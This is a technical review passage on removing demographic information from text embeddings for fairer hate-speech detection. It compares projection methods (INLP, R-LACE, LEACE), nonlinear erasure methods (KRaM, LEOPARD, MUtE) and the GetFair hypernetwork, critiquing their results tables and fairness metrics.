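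Park and Cho later compared projection methods on abusive tweets, using fBERT, a version of BERT trained on offensive tweets, as the encoder. They measured bias by comparing tweets containing male terms with those containing female terms. One of the methods, SentDebias, applies hard debiasing to whole sentences. Each table cell gives AUC, FPED and FNED as percentages.

| Dataset | No debiasing | SentDebias | INLP |
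|---|---|---|---|
| Founta (abuse) | 93.8 / 2.3 / 3.7 | 93.6 / 2.5 / 3.5 | 93.7 / 1.9 / 6.3 |
| OLID (offensive language) | 84.1 / 0.6 / 3.5 | 83.4 / 0.6 / 3.5 | 75.5 / 0.4 / 0.4 |
| CMSB (sexism) | 96.5 / 0.1 / 9.5 | 96.3 / 0.0 / 4.4 | 88.2 / 0.5 / 12.4 |
| Waseem (includes sexism) | 90.8 / 1.6 / 9.4 | 90.6 / 1.4 / 5.3 | 86.2 / 24.6 / 6.1 |

INLP lowered AUC by 4.6 to 8.6 points on three of the four datasets, and on Waseem it turned a small gap in false positives into a very large one. SentDebias lowered AUC by less than one point on all four datasets and nearly halved FNED on the two that cover sexism. Park and Cho ran these methods as baselines for their own method, so they may not have tuned INLP fully. Still, INLP often removes dozens of directions, some of which probably help to detect abuse.

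### Removing one direction instead of many

An example with four posts, two about Muslims and two about Christians, shows why INLP removes more than it needs to. Two numbers represent each post, and the second is 1 for toxic posts and −1 for harmless ones.

| Post | Original | INLP, first round | Mean difference removed | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims, toxic | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
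| Muslims, harmless | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Christians, toxic | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Christians, harmless | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The first number minus the second is 1 for both posts about Muslims and −1 for both posts about Christians, so a linear classifier learns to separate the groups by this difference. INLP removes the corresponding direction, (1, −1). The groups' averages still differ afterwards, at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so a new classifier can do better than guessing. A second round removes the remaining direction and leaves every post at (0, 0), which also destroys the information about toxicity.

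The direction between the two group averages is the better choice. The original averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so this direction is horizontal. Removing it sets the first number to 0. This makes the averages equal and preserves the second number, which separates toxic from harmless posts.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, found such directions with R-LACE. This method trains a linear classifier to predict the group while adjusting a projection to maximize the classifier's loss. The projection may remove only a fixed number of directions, often just one. R-LACE looks for the direction whose removal hurts every linear classifier, whereas INLP removes the direction that the current classifier uses. Because projections are hard to adjust in small steps, R-LACE also allows weighted averages of projections during training.

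Removing one direction from GloVe vectors with R-LACE reduced the accuracy of linear gender prediction to about 50%, which INLP had not reached after removing 20 directions. Ravfogel and colleagues also used BERT representations of short biographies to predict people's professions. The last column shows a typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identifies their profession.

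| Method | Gender probe accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |

R-LACE hid gender from linear probes as well as INLP did, and it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points instead of 7.2. The gap shrank by only a quarter, although the linear probe's accuracy had fallen almost to chance. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed the direction between the group averages instead of searching for one. On word vectors, one such projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did and disturbed the other relations between words less.

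### Why equal averages defeat every linear classifier

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that equal group averages are necessary and sufficient to hide the target group from linear probes. A linear probe gives each post vector s a raw score w · s + b. A group's average score equals the score of its average vector, so groups with the same average vector have the same average score, whatever weights the probe uses.

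The usual logarithmic loss is convex (its graph curves upwards), so the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average. For example, suppose a probe gives raw scores of −1 and 3 to two posts outside the group it is trained to detect. Their losses are 0.31 and 3.05, an average of 1.68. If both posts had the average score of 1, each would have a loss of only 1.31. A probe would therefore do at least as well if it gave every post in a group that group's average score. When both groups have the same average score, this means giving every post the same score, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

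The converse also holds. If the averages differ, a probe can lower its loss by giving a small weight to the difference.

The guarantee covers loss but not every use of a score. For example, if the posts about one group score −2, 1 and 1, and those about another score 2, −1 and −1, both averages are 0, but a threshold at 0 still puts four of the six posts in the correct group. Likewise, a linear hate-speech classifier could flag different shares of two groups' posts even though their average raw scores are equal.

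LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

LEACE first subtracts the overall average μ from the vector x. The matrix W then rescales the space so the data vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the component correlated with the group, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and LEACE subtracts the result from x. LEACE calculates all this directly from averages and correlations, with no training.

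In the example with four posts, LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂). This moves every post by 1, so the average squared change is 1. Setting the first number to 0 moves two posts by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, so the average squared change is 2. LEACE's average is lower because the two numbers are correlated, and LEACE uses the second to estimate what the first should be without the group information.

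On the biographies, LEACE lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the same edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened to 0.158, reversing most of the gain in fairness.

### What LEACE leaves open

LEACE addresses the part of Gonen and Goldberg's objection that concerns hand-picked directions. Removing the "she" minus "he" direction left others from which a linear probe could recover gender, whereas LEACE provably leaves none in the data used to fit it. On new posts, the groups' average embeddings may still differ slightly, especially for groups with few examples.

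Linear projection changes the vectors as little as possible, so most neighbours probably stay close together. Words or posts with the same stereotype may therefore still cluster.

The guarantee also covers all posts together, not toxic and harmless posts separately, while error rates are calculated for each separately. If 30% of posts about gay people and 5% of posts about Christians are toxic, a classifier that gave every toxic post a raw score of 1 and every harmless post 0 would average 0.30 for the first group and 0.05 for the second. LEACE forces these averages to be equal, so the scores must either differ between groups among toxic posts, harmless posts or both, or stop distinguishing toxic from harmless posts on average.

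In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that this conflict arises whenever a two-valued label and a two-valued attribute are associated. They also tested LEACE on photographs of faces with four encoders, and with every encoder they could still recover the attribute among images with the same label. Their variant instead equalises the averages within each label. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem in 2020, and in their classification experiments they trained each INLP classifier on examples with a single label.

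The other part of the objection, that nonlinear classifiers can recover the removed information, remains unanswered. If posts about one group lie at −3 and 3 and posts about another at −1 and 1, both groups average 0, but a probe that measures distance from 0 can identify the group of every post. After R-LACE, nonlinear classifiers still predicted the gender bias of GloVe vectors with more than 90% accuracy. A detector cannot use such patterns if the projection comes directly before a linear last layer. Sun and colleagues' recurrent network can, because it processes the word vectors through nonlinear layers. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the rest of the representation, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

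## Nonlinear erasure tested on Jigsaw comments

A projection such as LEACE makes the groups' average representations equal, but a small neural network can still identify the group if each group's representations are distributed differently around that average.

Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, represent each comment. The first is 1 for comments about politics and −1 for all others. The second is 1 for angry comments and −1 for calm ones. In this invented dataset, comments about Muslims are angry when they concern politics and calm otherwise, and comments about Christians are the reverse.

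| Comments about | Politics | Other subjects | Average | Size of x₁ + x₂, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Christians | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The averages are equal, so linear probes fail to identify the group. But the last column identifies it every time, and a network can compute that column with only two hidden units, as max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂). A hate-speech classifier with a hidden layer could learn the same pattern.

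Real embeddings contain such patterns too. In *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023), Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues trained nonlinear probes to predict the dialect of tweets from BERT representations. The probes' accuracy was 87.7% on the original vectors, 82.1% after R-LACE and 69.5% after INLP, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### What complete erasure requires

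Let X be the original representation, A the group and Z = f(X) the erased representation. Concept erasure has two aims:

P(Z | A = a) is the same for every group a

I(Z; X) is as large as possible

The first aim concerns the whole distribution of Z, not just its average. If it is met, no probe of any kind can beat guessing. A function that turns every comment into the same vector would meet it, so the second aim is needed. I(Z; X) is the mutual information between the two representations, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in bits.

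*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), by some of the same researchers, proves that a perfectly erased representation Z can keep at most H(X | A) bits, the uncertainty about the original representation X that remains once the group A is known. A method reaches this limit if Z and A together determine X exactly.

If four comments are equally likely, a toxic and a harmless one about Muslims and a toxic and a harmless one about Christians, identifying one of them takes 2 bits. The group accounts for 1 bit, so erasure can keep the other. f could do this by giving both toxic comments one vector and both harmless comments another. But it could also give one vector to the toxic comment about Muslims and the harmless one about Christians, and another to the remaining two. This meets the formal aims equally well, because it also hides the group and keeps 1 bit, but nobody could tell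 from Z whether a comment is toxic.

In theory, hiding which of five religions a comment mentions requires removing at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, a tiny part of what an embedding can hold. Practical methods lose much more. A fixed function can reach the limit only if the groups' distributions are identical apart from relabelling. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proposes a method that adds randomness when they are not. In its test on Jigsaw comments, hiding religion made toxicity scores depend less on religion, with little increase in prediction error. The method's guarantee assumes that the distributions are known, but with 3,072 numbers per comment, the researchers had to estimate them.

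### KRaM: spreading each group out

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' earlier method, KRaM, trains a neural network f to scatter the members of each group among the other groups. The encoder stays frozen, and f needs identity labels but no toxicity labels. The method builds on a formula for the number of bits needed to store a set of vectors at a given precision, which is larger when the vectors point in more directions:

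R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + c ZZᵀ)

R(Z | K) = ½ log₂ det(I + c (ZZᵀ ⊙ K))

Each row of Z is one erased comment, so ZZᵀ lists how similar every pair of comments is. The constant c depends on the number of comments, the length of the vectors and the precision. K lists how similar the identity labels of each pair are, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In the simplest case, K is 1 for two comments about the same group and 0 otherwise, so R(Z | K) measures only the spread within groups. Training maximises

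R(Z | K) − λ |R(Z) − b|

where b is the spread of the original vectors. The first term pushes comments about the same group apart. The second keeps the overall spread roughly constant. Without it, the whole space could expand and leave the groups separable. Shrinking the space instead would hide the group but make all comments nearly identical.

For example, if two comments about Muslims both lie at (1, 0) and two about Christians both lie at (0, 1), then with c = 1, R(Z) and R(Z | K) are both 1.58. If one comment from each group then swaps positions with the other, each group has one comment at each point. R(Z) is still 1.58, but R(Z | K) rises to 2, and a comment's position no longer indicates its group.

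Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested KRaM on GPT-3.5 embeddings of Jigsaw's news comments. One experiment erased religion, and the other erased what the paper calls gender, which includes sexual orientation. Each used only comments with at least one identity label of that kind. The labels are scores for each category, such as Muslim or Jewish, so a comment can be labeled as mentioning several groups. K compares the full lists of scores.

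| Erased concept | Training comments | Toxicity accuracy before | Toxicity accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 72,000 | 93.2% | 92.1% |
| Gender and sexual orientation | 106,000 | 91.9% | 90.1% |

The researchers call these losses minimal, but most comments are harmless, so accuracy starts high and even a small drop can mean a large relative increase in errors. The classifier made about 16% more mistakes after religion was erased and about 22% more after gender was erased. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the extra mistakes were false alarms or missed toxic comments.

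The identity labels are scores, so the paper reports the error of new nonlinear probes instead of their accuracy. For religion, this error was up to 76% higher after KRaM than after the best competing method. That is good evidence that KRaM removes more information than its competitors, but it doesn't show how close the probes were to guessing. The fairness measure, a version of demographic parity for scores, also improved for most religions. Demographic parity can't show whether harmless comments about Muslims get flagged less often.

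Results on other data are easier to interpret. On the dialect tweets, KRaM lowered the probe's accuracy from 87.7% to 54.0%, and the accuracy of sentiment prediction from 75.5% to 72.4%. With a linear f, the probe's accuracy was 67.5%, so the nonlinear network helped. But it also changed the vectors more. After the researchers erased gender from GloVe word vectors, the overlap between each word's old and new neighbours was 0.65, on a scale where random vectors score 0.50 and unchanged vectors score 1.

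### LEOPARD: a projection that matches distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, returned to projection to try to avoid this distortion. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages. It measures the mismatch by comparing how similar vectors are within groups and between groups, and this measure is zero only when the distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

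Hiding a group from nonlinear probes this way requires removing far more than the one direction that is enough for a linear probe. On BERT representations of biographies, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions reduced a gender probe's accuracy to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing. On the dialect tweets, the probe still reached 57.2% with only 15 of 300 dimensions kept. Saillenfest and Lemberger conclude that projections are inherently limited when a model encodes a concept nonlinearly.

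### MUtE: predict the group, then align it

Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, keeps the aim of matching distributions but drops the restriction to projections. MUtE ("maximum utility-preserving erasure") first trains a classifier to predict the group from the embedding. It then repeats two operations:

1. Rotate all the vectors in the same way, so that each number becomes a mixture of the previous ones. The rotation follows the main directions of variation in one group, and the groups take turns.
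2. Replace each number with its rank among comments about the same group, then convert the rank to the corresponding value on a standard bell curve.

The second operation is

x ← Φ⁻¹(Fₖ(x))

where Fₖ(x) is the share of comments about group k with a value below x, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a position on the bell curve. Suppose a value of 2 is higher than 84% of the values for comments about Muslims, and a value of −0.5 is higher than 84% of those for comments about Christians. Both become about 1. One round matches the groups on each number taken separately. Repeated rotations expose the remaining differences in how the numbers combine, including patterns like the one in the example about politics and anger.

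This also partly addresses the problem of arbitrary pairings. The first round mostly shifts each group so that the centres coincide. If changing "Muslim" to "Christian" in a comment moves its embedding by roughly the same amount whatever else the comment says, the two versions should end up in nearly the same place. Saillenfest relies on evidence that language models often encode concepts as such shifts, and warns that the method may behave unpredictably where they do not.

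MUtE learns the ranks from comments with known groups, but for a new comment it relies on the group the classifier predicts. Suppose the classifier mistakes the comment about Christians with the value −0.5 for one about Muslims. Among comments about Muslims, −0.5 might be higher than only 10% of values, so MUtE would change it to −1.28 instead of 1. Saillenfest proves that such mistakes slow the convergence to the bell curve and make it impossible to guarantee a perfect match. The upper bound on the slowdown grows with the classifier's error rate.

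In a test on artificial data, wrong group predictions did little damage to erasure. Probes initially identified the group with 94% accuracy in one dataset and 81% in another, where the groups overlapped more. After 20 rounds, accuracy fell to chance in both. But when MUtE converted misclassified points into their counterparts in the other group, it moved them in roughly the opposite direction from the correct one. A wrong prediction may therefore distort a comment's content even when it does not reveal the group.

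The Jigsaw experiment used GPT-4 embeddings of 96,492 comments, each labelled with one of five religions, and ran for 150 rounds. Saillenfest reports that MUtE consistently lowered the accuracy of nonlinear probes to that of always guessing the most common group, while the original embeddings could still be reconstructed with little error. The paper tests accuracy and fairness on a further task only with biographies and tweets. So MUtE appears to hide religion in these embeddings, but its effect on toxicity detection is unknown.

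The set-up also differs from what a platform would need. Every comment in the test has a religion label, so MUtE had no category for most of what people post. The method handles only one label per comment, so a comment that mentions both Muslims and Christians has to count as one or the other.

The biographies allow a rough comparison of the three methods:

| Method | Gender probe accuracy | Profession accuracy |
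|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| MUtE | 53.2% | 70.2% |

MUtE hid gender best and lost the least accuracy, but KRaM produced a fairer classifier. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicted their profession fell from 0.164 to 0.091 with MUtE and to 0.056 with KRaM.

### Entangled content and weak probes

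Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, follow the formal aims more directly. They train an encoder e to produce the erased vector and a decoder d to rebuild the original from that vector plus the group label:

loss = ‖x − d(e(x), a)‖² + λ · dependence between e(x) and a

Because the decoder receives the group a separately, the erased vector need not contain it. If reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero, the method reaches the limit of H(X | A) bits. On the biographies, profession accuracy was 72.3% and gender probe accuracy was 54.7%. Compared with MUtE, profession accuracy and gender leakage were both slightly higher.

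They nevertheless warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness, since an attribute can be entangled with content that the task needs. Their proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the group. To test what happens when this assumption fails, they generated artificial data from three hidden numbers and made the group depend on the first. As they strengthened this link, probes still predicted the group no better than chance and the other two numbers remained recoverable, but the first gradually disappeared from the erased vectors.

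In Jigsaw's data, toxicity is partly tied to the group a comment is about. If the most hostile 20% of comments about Muslims are toxic, but only the most hostile 10% of those about Christians, then a comment more hostile than 84% of those about its own group is toxic in the first case but not in the second. A MUtE number that measured hostility would have the same value for both comments, about 1. A comment's meaning can also be tied to the group. The complaint that too few synagogues are on fire is hateful because of what a synagogue is, so a representation that hides the religion must still show that the building is a place of worship.

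Simai and colleagues also warn that "too little erasure can give a false sense of protection". A weak probe makes this more likely. Much earlier work used the scikit-learn software library's standard network, which has one hidden layer of 100 units. The KRaM and MUtE papers both took their probes from this library. Simai and colleagues use five hidden layers and keep the best of three attempts, but even this probe missed some information. On one set of dialect tweets, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time, a four-layer network recovered the dialect 52.9% of the time, while a simple method that compares each tweet with its nearest neighbours reached 57.3%.

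They also tested for dependence without training a probe. For each sample size, they drew 20 separate samples of tweets and checked whether the erased vectors were related to dialect. They found a relation in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, 4 of the samples of 2,000, and 13 of the samples of 5,000. Chance alone would produce about one in each set of 20. The remaining dependence is weak, but a toxicity classifier that trains on hundreds of thousands of comments has far more data to learn it from.

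## GetFair: a separate filter for each target group, including new ones

Every method described so far needs labelled posts about each group it hides. MUtE, for example, ranks a comment among other comments about the same group, so it doesn't work for a group that its training data never mention. Platforms regularly face this problem, because a new forum, a war or a pandemic can lead to hostility towards people whom older datasets barely cover. Yoder and colleagues found that hate-speech detection itself is also less accurate for such groups, and *Tad* (Xi and Singh, 2024) reports that current models fail when a target is missing from the training data.

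Chen and colleagues designed GetFair, short for "generalizable target-aware fairness", to handle groups that the training posts do not mention. It uses each group's name to produce a separate filter for that group. The filter is a small network between the encoder and the classifier.

### A network that produces filters

A filter turns the post representation s into a new version, s̃, that should not reveal the target group. Chen and colleagues doubt that one filter can remove the traces of every group, so they want one for each. Training the filters separately has two drawbacks. With 256 numbers per post, as in their experiments, each single-layer filter adds 256 × 257 = 65,792 weights. Worse, a filter can learn only from posts about its own group, so the filter for a new group would be untrained.

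GetFair trains a hypernetwork instead, which is a network whose output is the weights of another network:

[Wₜ, bₜ] = h(t)

s̃ = Wₜ s + bₜ

Here t is a vector for the group's name, h is the hypernetwork, and Wₜ and bₜ are the weights and constants of that group's filter. Chen and colleagues use 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors for t, averaging them when a name has several words, such as "mental illness". "Muslim" occurs in contexts similar to those of "Christian" and "Jewish", so the three vectors should be similar. A hypernetwork trained on posts about Christians and Jews can therefore produce a plausible filter for Muslims, even if no training post is about Muslims. This would not work if each group were represented by an arbitrary number or by a vector learned during training.

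The word vectors also cause problems. GloVe has one vector per word, so its vector for "white" combines the word's use for people with its use for paint and snow. It also has no vector for words coined after it was trained, which could include the "emerging buzzword" that Chen and colleagues mention as a possible new target.

### Low-rank weights

Producing 65,792 good weights from 300 numbers is hard, and holding a different full-size filter in memory for each group slows training. GetFair therefore builds each filter from three smaller matrices:

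[Wₜ, bₜ] = Uₜ Mₜ Vₜ

Uₜ is a 256 × K matrix, Mₜ is K × K, and Vₜ is K × 257. The hypernetwork therefore produces only 514 numbers when K = 1, and 2,590 when K = 5. Chen and colleagues used a single-layer filter for both datasets, with K = 1 for Jigsaw's comments and K = 5 for the other dataset.

With K set to 1, Vₜ reduces a post's 256 numbers to one weighted sum, and Uₜ turns that sum into a position on a line. By the published equations, all posts that mention only Muslims lie on the same line and differ only in their position on it. That position can be enough for detection, since the classifier reduces each post to one score anyway. But the direction of the line depends on the group's name, so it reveals the group unless the hypernetwork produces the same direction for every group. Training discourages different directions for the groups in the training data, but there is no such check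 for new groups.

### Posts about several groups

A post about Muslim women needs two filters. GetFair averages the weights of the two filters and applies the averaged filter once. Chen and colleagues argue that applying each filter separately and averaging the results would bring target information back, because the filter for women leaves traces of "Muslim" in its output and vice versa.

For a single layer with nothing after it, however, averaging the filters' outputs gives the same result as averaging the filters themselves. For example, if a post is represented by the single number s = 2 and the two filters are 0.2s + 0.1 and 0.6s − 0.3, their outputs are 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7. Averaging the filters first gives 0.4s − 0.1, which also outputs 0.7.

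Yet F1 on Jigsaw's data fell from 0.73 to 0.39 when Chen and colleagues averaged the outputs instead of the weights. Something outside the equations must explain this, perhaps an activation function after the layer, separate averages for U, M and V, or a training run that went wrong. Until someone finds the cause, the drop is poor evidence that averaging weights hides groups better than averaging outputs.

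### Similar groups, similar filters

A hypernetwork could fit the most frequent groups and produce nearly the same filter for all the others. To prevent this, GetFair adds a penalty that Chen and colleagues call semantic gap alignment:

L(align) = Σ (cos(t, t′) − cos(Θₜ, Θₜ′))²

The sum runs over pairs of training groups, Θₜ is the full list of weights in group t's filter, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the vectors for "Christian" and "Jewish" have a similarity of 0.7 and their filters have a similarity of 0.9, the penalty is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, and training makes the filters less similar.

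This assumes that groups whose names have similar GloVe vectors are also encoded similarly in post representations. Chen and colleagues plot the name vectors and the filters side by side, and the distances match. But the penalty enforces this match, so the plots don't show that the filters remove the right information.

### The discriminator and the imitation loss

GetFair's adversary, which Chen and colleagues call a discriminator, is a three-layer network trained to predict the target groups a post mentions from s̃. It gives a separate probability for each training group, because a post can mention several. It has no output for groups outside the training data.

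The hate-speech classifier also works on s̃. To limit the loss of accuracy, Chen and colleagues add an imitation loss, which compares the classifier's score ŷ for the filtered post with its score ŷ′ for the unfiltered one:

L(imitate) = ŷ log(ŷ / ŷ′) + (1 − ŷ) log((1 − ŷ) / (1 − ŷ′))

The loss is zero when the two scores are equal, and it counts three times as much as the ordinary detection loss.

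Imitating the unfiltered score could also bring back its bias. Suppose the classifier scores "I am a gay man" at 0.8 without the filter and 0.3 with it. The detection loss is 0.36 and three times the imitation loss is 1.75, for a total of 2.11. If the filtered post also scored 0.8, the total would be 1.61. As long as the unfiltered score stays at 0.8, the total is lowest at a filtered score of about 0.62, which is still high enough to flag this harmless post at a threshold of 0.5.

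Because the same classifier produces both the filtered and unfiltered scores, training could also close the gap between them by lowering the unfiltered score. Chen and colleagues expect a similar effect, and argue that imitation makes the classifier less dependent on the target.

### The alternating algorithm

Training repeats two steps until the losses stop improving:

1. Draw one batch of posts and adjust the discriminator to predict their groups, with everything else fixed.
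2. Fix the discriminator, draw five more batches, and after each one adjust the hypernetwork, the classifier and the encoder to minimise the combined loss.

The combined loss is

L(hate) + μ · L(align) + 3 · L(imitate) − 0.9 · L(discriminator)

where μ is 0.9 for Jigsaw's data and 0.5 for the other dataset. The minus sign rewards the filter when the discriminator is wrong, not when it is uncertain, as in gradient reversal. The discriminator also gets only one update for every five on the other side. It may therefore lag behind the encoder even more than the adversaries that Elazar and Goldberg tested, and high error on its part would be weak evidence that the group is gone.

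### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Besides Jigsaw's comments, Chen and colleagues used the Measuring Hate Speech (MHS) corpus of English posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. *Rating the Raters* (2026) gives its size as 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators. The annotators answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether it is disrespectful to whether it dehumanises people or calls for genocide. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), which introduced the corpus, uses a statistical model to combine the answers into a continuous score and to estimate how each annotator's perspective affects the ratings. Chen and colleagues reduced this score to a yes-or-no label.

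Annotators also stated whether a comment was directed at or about people on the basis of race, religion, gender and so on. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) counts a category as a comment's target if at least half of the comment's annotators chose it. Only 48 comments in the corpus had no target, so the corpus is very different from an ordinary stream of posts.

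GetFair's experiments treat these broad categories as the target groups. The filter for "religion" is meant to hide that a post is about religion, which Schäfer and colleagues would call unlearning the class. The fairness scores compare posts about religion with posts about sexuality, so a classifier that treats Muslims worse than Christians could still get a perfect score. The corpus would allow a finer test, since the *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists 42 subgroups.

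In each of four settings, Chen and colleagues removed all posts about two groups from the training data. Every test post mentions at least one of those two groups, and may also mention a group that appeared in training.

| Setting | Groups in training | Held-out groups | Training posts | Test posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw 1 | men, women, gay people, Christians, Jews, Black people, people with mental illness | Muslims, white people | 110,221 | 12,004 |
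| Jigsaw 2 | men, gay people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, white people, people with mental illness | women, Black people | 88,578 | 11,181 |
| MHS 1 | race, origin, age, gender, disability | religion, sexuality | 18,703 | 2,985 |
| MHS 2 | race, origin, gender, religion, sexuality | age, disability | 31,392 | 559 |

The Jigsaw settings are an easier test than the MHS settings because each held-out group is closely related to one in the training data, as Muslims are to Christians and women are to men, whereas the MHS settings leave out whole categories.

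### Normalised equality differences and HF

Chen and colleagues divide the equality differences FPED and FNED by the number of groups n:

nFPED = FPED / n

nFNED = FNED / n

They then combine the two into a single figure, harmonic fairness (HF), where lower is better:

HF = 2 × nFPED × nFNED / (nFPED + nFNED)

F1 is also a harmonic mean, which suits it because a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so high precision can't make up for poor recall. But lower is better for HF, so one low number can make up for a high one. A classifier with an nFPED of zero has a perfect HF of zero even if it misses hate against one group far more often than hate against another.

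### Results on held-out groups

The last two columns below follow from the published accuracy and F1 and the numbers of test posts. "Hateful" means toxic in Jigsaw's case.

| Setting | Accuracy | F1 | nFPED | nFNED | HF | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw 1 | 0.737 | 0.726 | 0.0028 | 0.0087 | 0.0042 | 70% | 23% |
| Jigsaw 2 | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.0011 | 0.0569 | 0.0023 | 75% | 20% |
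| MHS 1 | 0.711 | 0.659 | 0.0081 | 0.0041 | 0.0055 | 56% | 13% |
| MHS 2 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.0019 | 0.0124 | 0.0033 | 80% | 39% |

Accuracy looks low partly because Chen and colleagues balanced the test sets, so about half the posts are hateful and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The false positive rates are still high. Only 11% of posts in the Jigsaw 1 training data are hateful. If a platform had the same share, nearly three out of four posts that this detector flagged would be harmless.

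Jigsaw 2 has the best HF of the four settings but also by far the largest gap in false negatives. If nFNED covers only the two held-out groups and few posts mention both, its value of 0.0569 means the detector's miss rates for hate against women and against Black people differ by about 11 percentage points. This gap barely shows in HF because nFPED is very small.

Chen and colleagues compared GetFair with five other debiasing methods. THSD and SAM work on the words of a post, FairReprogram adds a learned trigger to the input, LWBC uses a committee of classifiers to find and reweight posts that contradict the bias, and FEAG counters spurious correlations by augmenting features. These are the results for Jigsaw 1, with the first two columns again worked out from accuracy and F1:

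| Method | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | nFPED | nFNED | HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THSD | 23% | 4% | 0.0074 | 0.0537 | 0.0129 |
| FairReprogram | 46% | 9% | 0.0176 | 0.0563 | 0.0268 |
| SAM | 79% | 51% | 0.1300 | 0.1354 | 0.1326 |
| LWBC | 90% | 88% | 0.0138 | 0.0207 | 0.0166 |
| FEAG | 27% | 3% | 0.0027 | 0.0358 | 0.0051 |
| GetFair | 70% | 23% | 0.0028 | 0.0087 | 0.0042 |

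Several of the competing methods are barely usable as detectors. FEAG's nFPED is nearly equal to GetFair's, but FEAG flags almost nothing, so its false positive rates can't differ much between target groups. GetFair's result is better than FEAG's because it produces many more false positives and still keeps the rates similar across groups.

In MHS 1, LWBC has a better HF than GetFair (0.0046 against 0.0055), but its accuracy is 50%. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged about 99% of the harmless posts. HF and the equality differences it combines therefore have to be read alongside accuracy.

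GetFair still comes first in the same three settings, and second to LWBC in MHS 1, when nFPED and nFNED are combined with an ordinary average instead of the harmonic mean. Its margin over the next-best method grows in the two Jigsaw settings.

The fairness figures for MHS 2, though, mean very little, because the test set has only 282 harmless posts. If half concern age and half disability, an unbiased detector's false positive rates for the two groups would typically differ by about five percentage points by chance, giving an nFPED of about 0.02. GetFair's 0.0019 is a tenth of that, so much of it must be due to luck. Chen and colleagues report a single figure for each result and don't indicate how much it varies between training runs.

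### The missing baseline

The results table has no row for a plain BERT classifier trained on the same posts without debiasing. This is a serious omission, because readers can't tell how much bias there was to remove or how much removing it reduced accuracy. The comparison with rival methods doesn't answer either question, since a method can beat five weak detectors and still be worse than no debiasing. In Schäfer and colleagues' experiment with religion, BERT without debiasing did almost as well on the unfamiliar topic as the best adversarial model.

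Two of Chen and colleagues' other experiments give indirect evidence that the filter does something. They varied the weight of the discriminator's loss from 0.1 to 0.9, and HF improved quickly up to 0.5 and more slowly after that, while F1 changed less. They did not try a weight of zero. They also removed or changed one component at a time, in the first setting of each dataset:

| Version | Jigsaw F1 | Jigsaw HF | MHS F1 | MHS HF |
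|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GetFair | 0.726 | 0.0042 | 0.659 | 0.0055 |
| Without imitation loss | 0.719 | 0.0193 | 0.644 | 0.0051 |
| Without semantic gap alignment | 0.718 | 0.0432 | 0.671 | 0.0152 |
| Averaging filtered posts, not filters | 0.385 | 0.0284 | 0.487 | 0.0077 |

Removing semantic gap alignment has the clearest effect, making HF ten times as high on Jigsaw's data and nearly three times as high on MHS. HF can never be more than twice the smaller of its two parts, so when it is 0.0432, nFPED and nFNED must both be above 0.02. For held-out groups, it evidently matters that the filters vary with the groups' names in an orderly way.

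The imitation loss did less harm than the example with "I am a gay man" suggests it could. Removing it worsened HF on Jigsaw's data and barely changed it on MHS. Chen and colleagues think the small loss of accuracy made errors more uneven, but a drop of less than one point in F1 seems too small to explain a more than fourfold rise in HF. Variation between runs could be part of the reason.

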